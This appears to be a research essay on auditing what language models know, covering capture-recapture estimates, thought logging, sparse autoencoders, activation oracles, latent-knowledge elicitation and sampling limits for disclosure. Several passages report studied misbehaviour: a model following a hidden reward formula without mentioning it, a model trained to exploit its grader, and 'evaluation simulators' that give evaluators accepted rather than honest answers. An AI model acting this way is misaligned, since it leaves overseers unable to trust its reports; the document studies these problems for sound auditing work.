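Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, can also estimate how many facts two lists have both missed. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. The share of marked fish in the second catch suggests what share of the lake's fish were in the first.

Suppose, using invented figures, that two crawls of one model produce lists of 1,000,000 and 800,000 facts, with 400,000 in common. The second list contains 40% of the facts on the first. If it also contains 40% of all the facts the model holds, the total is 800,000 / 0.4 = 2,000,000. The two lists together contain 1,400,000 different facts, so 600,000 would be missing from both. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two lists' lengths divided by the number of facts they share.

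The estimate assumes that a fact's appearance on one list doesn't make it more likely to appear on the other. But famous facts tend to turn up on both. Here is one way the same two lists could arise from a model that holds far more than 2,000,000 facts:

| | Held by the model | First list | Second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous facts | 500,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 320,000 |
| Obscure facts | 3,000,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 | 80,000 |
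| Total | 3,500,000 | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 400,000 |

The formula is right for each of the first two rows, but it misses 1,500,000 facts when applied to the lists as a whole, because the large overlap among famous facts makes the lists look more complete than they are.

Real crawls show this pattern. Giordano and Razniewski compared repeated crawls about Babylon, scoring the overlap between lists from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The score was 0.51 for the most popular quarter of entities and 0.22 for those missing from Wikidata.

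Other errors raise the estimate. If one list has "Marduk Temple" and the other has "Temple of Marduk", a program that compares names will miss the match. Invented entries rarely appear twice, so they lengthen both lists without adding to the overlap. Without knowing the size of each error, nobody can say whether an estimate for a real model is too high or too low.

Another approach uses the number of items that turn up only once or twice to estimate how many remain unseen. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) gives the classic example of the naturalist Corbet, who trapped butterflies for two years. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times and so on. The expected number of new species from two more years of trapping is 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + …, which comes to 75. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies to language models a refined formula that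 lets each item have its own chance of appearing, so it handles famous facts better. But a model that invents a new secret agent each time it is prompted would seem to have a huge store of rare knowledge. Neither method can detect facts that the prompt never brings out.

### What kind of list it is

Hu and colleagues note that "belief base" would be as good a name as "knowledge base", since the list includes falsehoods and contradictions. Whether its entries count as beliefs depends on which account of belief one accepts.

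For a dispositionalist, each triple is weak evidence of a stable disposition, because it records only what the model wrote on one occasion in response to one kind of prompt. Giordano and Razniewski address this by running the crawl ten times and keeping only the triples that appear in at least three runs. This removes many flukes, but the remaining triples still show only how the model lists facts, not whether it would use them when planning a trip or keep asserting them when a user objects.

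An interpretationist would treat the list as data and ask what the model was trying to do. The prompt casts the model as an expert in building knowledge bases and suggests how many facts to give, which is a reason to pad the list. An attempt to supply enough facts may explain the entry "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI" better than a belief that such an officer exists. The first version also has five entries for the river Elbe under different names. Three give its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km, so an interpretationist would have to decide whether the model has two beliefs, one belief that it sometimes misreports, or only a rough idea of the length.

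For a representationalist, the list is indirect evidence of what the model stores. It can include claims the model made up and omit facts it stores but does not output. Hu and colleagues divided an unofficial estimate of GPT-4o-mini's size, 8 billion weights, by the 101 million triples to get 79 weights per triple. They present this as a lower bound on how much such a model can store. But if the model invented 60% of the triples, only about 40 million could be stored facts, and the figure rises to about 200 weights per stored fact.

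### What triples cannot express

A triple holds two things and one relation between them. "Chemnitz is 75 km from Dresden" involves two cities and a distance, so GPT-5.1 put Dresden in the relation's name and wrote (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km). People can read this, but a program searching for facts about Dresden could easily miss it.

Conditionals fit the triple format even less well. A speaker who says "If the ferry is late, the bus will wait" connects two statements without asserting either. A more elaborate format could let triples refer to other triples, but the prompt doesn't specify one. It also doesn't require degrees of confidence, so a capital city that the model always gets right looks the same as a birthplace it half guessed. Adding a confidence number to each triple would help only if the reported numbers matched the model's credences.

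The list also mixes fact and fiction. Ghosh and colleagues found over 4,000 family relations between real people and fictional characters. For example, the character Alexander Hamilton in the musical *Hamilton* has a wife whom the list later describes as a real person.

The triples include almost no know-how, because a triple can record a step in a task but not whether the model can carry it out. They also omit tendencies, such as bringing the queen out early in chess, because the researchers asked the model what it knows about things in the world, not how it behaves.

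The articles in *LLMpedia* are ordinary prose, so they can include conditionals, qualifications and instructions. But to check the articles, Saeed and Razniewski had a model break each one into at most ten short claims, each with a single predicate and no hedging.

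## Can a model's knowledge be audited without a complete list?

A hospital that wants to know whether its model has learned patients' diagnoses needs a method that picks out diagnoses, including ones nobody thought to ask about, and a rough estimate of how many it misses. The 100 million statements in GPTKB would be little help with this.

### Logging a model's thoughts

In thought logging, Chalmers's proposal for a running list of a model's attitudes, the log of a chess program might have four entries:

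1. Goal: to win the game.
2. Judgment, with credence 0.8: moving the queen to square f8 will win.
3. Goal: to move the queen to f8.
4. Action: the program moves the queen to f8.

Lewis had suggested a more exact format for entries about Karl, the man in his thought experiment. Each entry gives the attitude (belief or desire), its degree, the time, and a sentence that expresses the proposition in a certain context. In this format, the second entry above would become "The program believes, to degree 0.8, at move 23, what the English sentence 'If I move my queen to f8, I will win' expresses in this game." The context determines who "I" refers to. Chalmers adds that a machine may have attitudes to propositions that neither our language nor its own can express, and that a log would need new notation for these.

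Since a full log may be endless, Chalmers suggests three substitutes. One is to log only active attitudes. This keeps the log finite but leaves out most of what the weights store, because any one prompt activates very little of it. If a model spent all day playing chess, its log wouldn't include facts about Paris or a patient's diagnosis. The diagnosis would be logged only if someone gave the model a prompt that brought it up.

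Another substitute is to log only the most significant attitudes, which requires a way to rank them by significance. "Ms Okafor was in room 12 on 3 March" would rank near the bottom by most measures, even though it is one of the three individually harmless entries that together suggest she has diabetes.

The remaining option is to search for attitudes that meet a criterion, such as "any belief about a named patient's health". This is the closest to an audit, because the auditor needs a criterion but not a list of the attitudes. Such a search is difficult to carry out, however, and Chalmers wrote in 2025 that there were no broad and reliable techniques for thought logging.

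Belief logs might also be the same for networks that are built differently. Suppose two networks both store that Paris is the capital of France. One also stores, as a separate item, that the capital is Paris or Lyon. The other works this out when asked, using a general procedure for "or". Both logs would contain the same two beliefs. But if a developer edits the stored capital to Marseille, the second network will stop accepting the "or" statement, while the first may still accept it.

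Chalmers describes an extension, mechanism logging, that would record the internal mechanism behind each attitude and so distinguish the two networks. Talk of beliefs still seems useful alongside such a log, although a critic could argue that it adds nothing to the mechanisms. A hospital, for example, first wants to know whether the model has the diagnosis, and needs the mechanism only when it tries to remove the diagnosis.

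### Finding what nobody asked about

Probes and causal tracing start from a proposition the researcher has chosen, so they can't turn up an unexpected one. A sparse autoencoder is more open-ended. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can approximately recover the original activations. In 2024, Anthropic trained one with 34 million units on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 100 units were active at a time, and just under half of the 34 million seemed to correspond to something recognisable, such as Rwanda, sadness or the Golden Gate Bridge.

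A running list of active units could reveal topics that nobody had asked about. But Chalmers points out that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to tell what the system is representing. The units for *kill* and *humans* could both be active whether the system was representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The list would also miss some concepts, since only just over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have a unit of their own.

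One remedy is to work out which concepts the model has joined. Chalmers describes a method that Feng and colleagues published in 2024, in which one probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third finds which name goes with which country. Together, the probes can recover a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method still covers only the kinds of proposition its designers had in mind.

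Models that reason in writing before they answer already produce whole propositions. But this reasoning often misstates why a model gave an answer, and, as Chalmers notes, it is likely to leave out important attitudes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one such omission in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Claude Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number when they asked for a random one, but when the developer's instructions also included a formula that rewarded even numbers, it nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The effect depended on small details of the prompt, but when it occurred, readers could not have learned from the model's text why it had disobeyed.

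### Describing activations in words

Some researchers train language models to describe activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents models that answer questions about another model's internal state. An activation oracle is usually a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Researchers insert the activations at placeholder positions in its prompt and add a question. They train it on activations whose source they know, with tasks such as predicting the words that came just before or after.

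*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word but never to write it. The oracles named the word in 17% to 65% of samples. All four did better when they had to choose from a list of 20 candidates, and accuracy sometimes more than doubled. Such a list helps an auditor who wants to know which of 20 common illnesses a model associates with a patient, but an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't write one.

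Asking the oracles how confident they were gave no useful signal. One reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Sampling 20 answers and counting how many agreed worked better, giving 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) used agreement as a filter. Without the filter, its oracle found the secret word 46.6% of the time. When only the items on which at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed were kept, 94.3% of those answers were right, but only 19.4% of the items were left. An auditor using this filter would have no usable answer for about four items in five.

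An oracle's answers can also seem to reveal what a model knows when they draw only on the prompt. The oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer from that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, descriptions of activations provided no information beyond the input text. The secret word test avoids this problem because the word isn't in the text.

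Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in words, without needing a question. One copy of the model turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so nobody has to label what any activation means.

Users of the tool have found things they weren't looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt in English. References to Russian appeared in the descriptions long before the reply began, and before anything in the prompt gave a plausible reason for them. The researchers therefore suspected the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies in the original language. They write that it is hard to imagine what question would have led them to notice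 this.

In a harder test, AI agents had to discover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the tool succeeded 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. The tool helped, but an agent that misses the motive in at least 85% of attempts can't establish that a model has no hidden motive.

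The descriptions convey themes well but details poorly. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) evaluated four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Given only the descriptions, another model answered questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense, with 79 to 86% accuracy. But the source text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93% of the descriptions' claims. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. A description of its activations correctly identified the topic as someone's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

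Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training itself allows false descriptions, because it rewards any text that contains enough information to identify the activation. A false description can do that, just as "the man drinking champagne" can pick out the right guest at a party even if his glass contains sparkling water. Lek and colleagues' results fit this argument, since unsupported claims became more common as the rebuilding improved. These errors affect the specific details an auditor most needs. A hospital, for example, can already guess that its model has read medical records, but wants to know whether the model is right about a particular patient's illness.

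There is some evidence that descriptions of a model's activations contain information the model can't report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. With nearly every phrasing of the question, it was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either, so the same test would show little about a stronger model.

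If a description doesn't mention something, that does little to show that the information is absent from the activations. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that it may be absent, that it may help too little in reconstructing the activations to be worth including, or that the autoencoder may not yet have learned to report it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that extra training can leave an oracle unable to report a concept that is present in the activations.

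Suppose a model has learned that Ms Okafor has diabetes. Here is what an auditor would need to find this out with each method.

| Method | What the auditor supplies | What the auditor might get back |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The statement that Ms Okafor has diabetes | A score for that statement |
| Sparse autoencoder | A text that mentions her | A list of active concepts that includes diabetes |
| Written reasoning | A task in which her illness matters | A sentence naming the illness, if the model writes one |
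| Activation oracle | A text that mentions her, and a question | The name of an illness, possibly a guess |
| Natural language autoencoder | A text that mentions her | A paragraph about medical records, perhaps with the wrong illness |

Only the probe requires the auditor to guess the diagnosis first, but every method needs an input related to Ms Okafor. A hospital can work through its list of patients, but someone checking for dangerous chemistry has no such list, and natural language autoencoders take too much compute to run on everything. They write about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a whole conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical.

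### Training a model to report what it knows

Auditing a model would be much simpler if developers could train it to answer honestly and then question it. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the difficulty of doing this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the people asking. Developers can reward correct answers to questions they can check, but they also want honest answers to questions they can't check.

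Friedl and colleagues, whose impossibility theorem dates from June 2026, define an honest answer as the one to which the system assigns the highest probability of being true. An honest answer can therefore be false, as when a football referee wrongly calls a player offside because of a linesman's mistaken report.

In the weather example, the developers ask about sunshine, which nobody measured. Suppose the evaluators work out the most likely answer from the same measurements as the system, but the system has become better at this than they are.

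| Measurements | System's best estimate | Evaluators' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| In training: hot, dry and still | Sunny | Sunny |
| In training: cold and wet | Not sunny | Not sunny |
| After training: hot and dry, with a strong south wind | Not sunny, because this wind brings dust | Sunny |

An "evaluation simulator" gives whatever answer the evaluators would accept. It differs from an honest system only in the last row, so a training procedure that selects only for performance in the first two rows may produce either.

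The outcome is worse if the evaluators make mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict. Under some technical conditions, every system that earns the maximum reward is then a simulator, because honest answers earn less reward when the evaluators are wrong.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, so that "sunshine" means the same to both, and that the system is never mistaken about its measurements. These assumptions make the developers' task easier, so dropping them would hardly make honesty more certain. The assumption easiest to challenge is that training is indifferent between systems that perform equally well. Real training may favour one of them, perhaps because it is simpler. But Friedl and colleagues call a procedure indifferent if, *for all the developers know*, it might produce either system. If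 training favoured honest systems without the developers knowing, an honest system would be more likely, but the developers would have no assurance that they had one.

The theorem matters less where the evaluators can always check the answer. A hospital with its patients' records can recognise a correct diagnosis, so it isn't in the weather developers' position. The theorem matters most for an auditor who wants to learn things that only the model knows.

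Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work use internal evidence. Two systems that behave identically in training may differ inside, and developers who could see the difference could reward the honest one. But they would have to avoid bringing the same problem back. For example, a probe trained on labelled statements may detect only what people would label true. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims in their autoencoders' descriptions by adding a short final training stage in which another model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised those it could refute. That may well help with claims about the source text, but it gives no direct feedback on claims about the model's beliefs that the judge can't check. Training on rebuilding alone doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, but it leaves Šekrst and Geld's problem unsolved.

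### What a clean sample shows

An auditor can also measure how often a model reveals something, which doesn't require settling what the model knows. Suppose an auditor randomly samples 3,000 of the queries users send to a medical chatbot, and none of the replies discloses a patient's diagnosis. If each reply independently has probability *p* of disclosing one, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 replies is (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%, because if it were any higher, a sample of this size would contain a disclosure more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of queries is a quick way to get the same limit.

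If the chatbot answers 10 million queries a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 disclosures a day. To bring the limit down to one a day, the tester would need to run about 30 million queries without a disclosure, which is three days of the chatbot's traffic.

The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises every disclosure. If the tester's method catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%, or 20,000 a day. The calculation assumes too that the queries are independent. Suppose the 3,000 were 30 questions in 100 wordings each, and the wording never affected whether the model disclosed anything. The sample would then count as only 30 queries, and the limit would rise to nearly 10%.

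Above all, the limit applies only to queries like those in the sample. Suppose that one query in 10,000 refers to a patient by number, and that the model discloses the diagnosis every time. That makes 1,000 disclosures a day, but a random sample of 3,000 queries has a 74% chance of containing no such query. The tester would find the problem at once in a separate sample of queries with patient numbers, but first someone has to suspect that the numbers matter. An open-ended method can prompt that suspicion even if it is unreliable. If it produces a description that mentions patient records when the prompt contains only a number, the tester has a reason to sample such prompts and can then check whether the suspicion was right.

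Someone trying to extract a diagnosis doesn't pick queries at random either, but keeps changing the prompt until one works. They may then publish that prompt, and thousands of people might send it the next day. The old limit would no longer apply, even though the model's weights hadn't changed.
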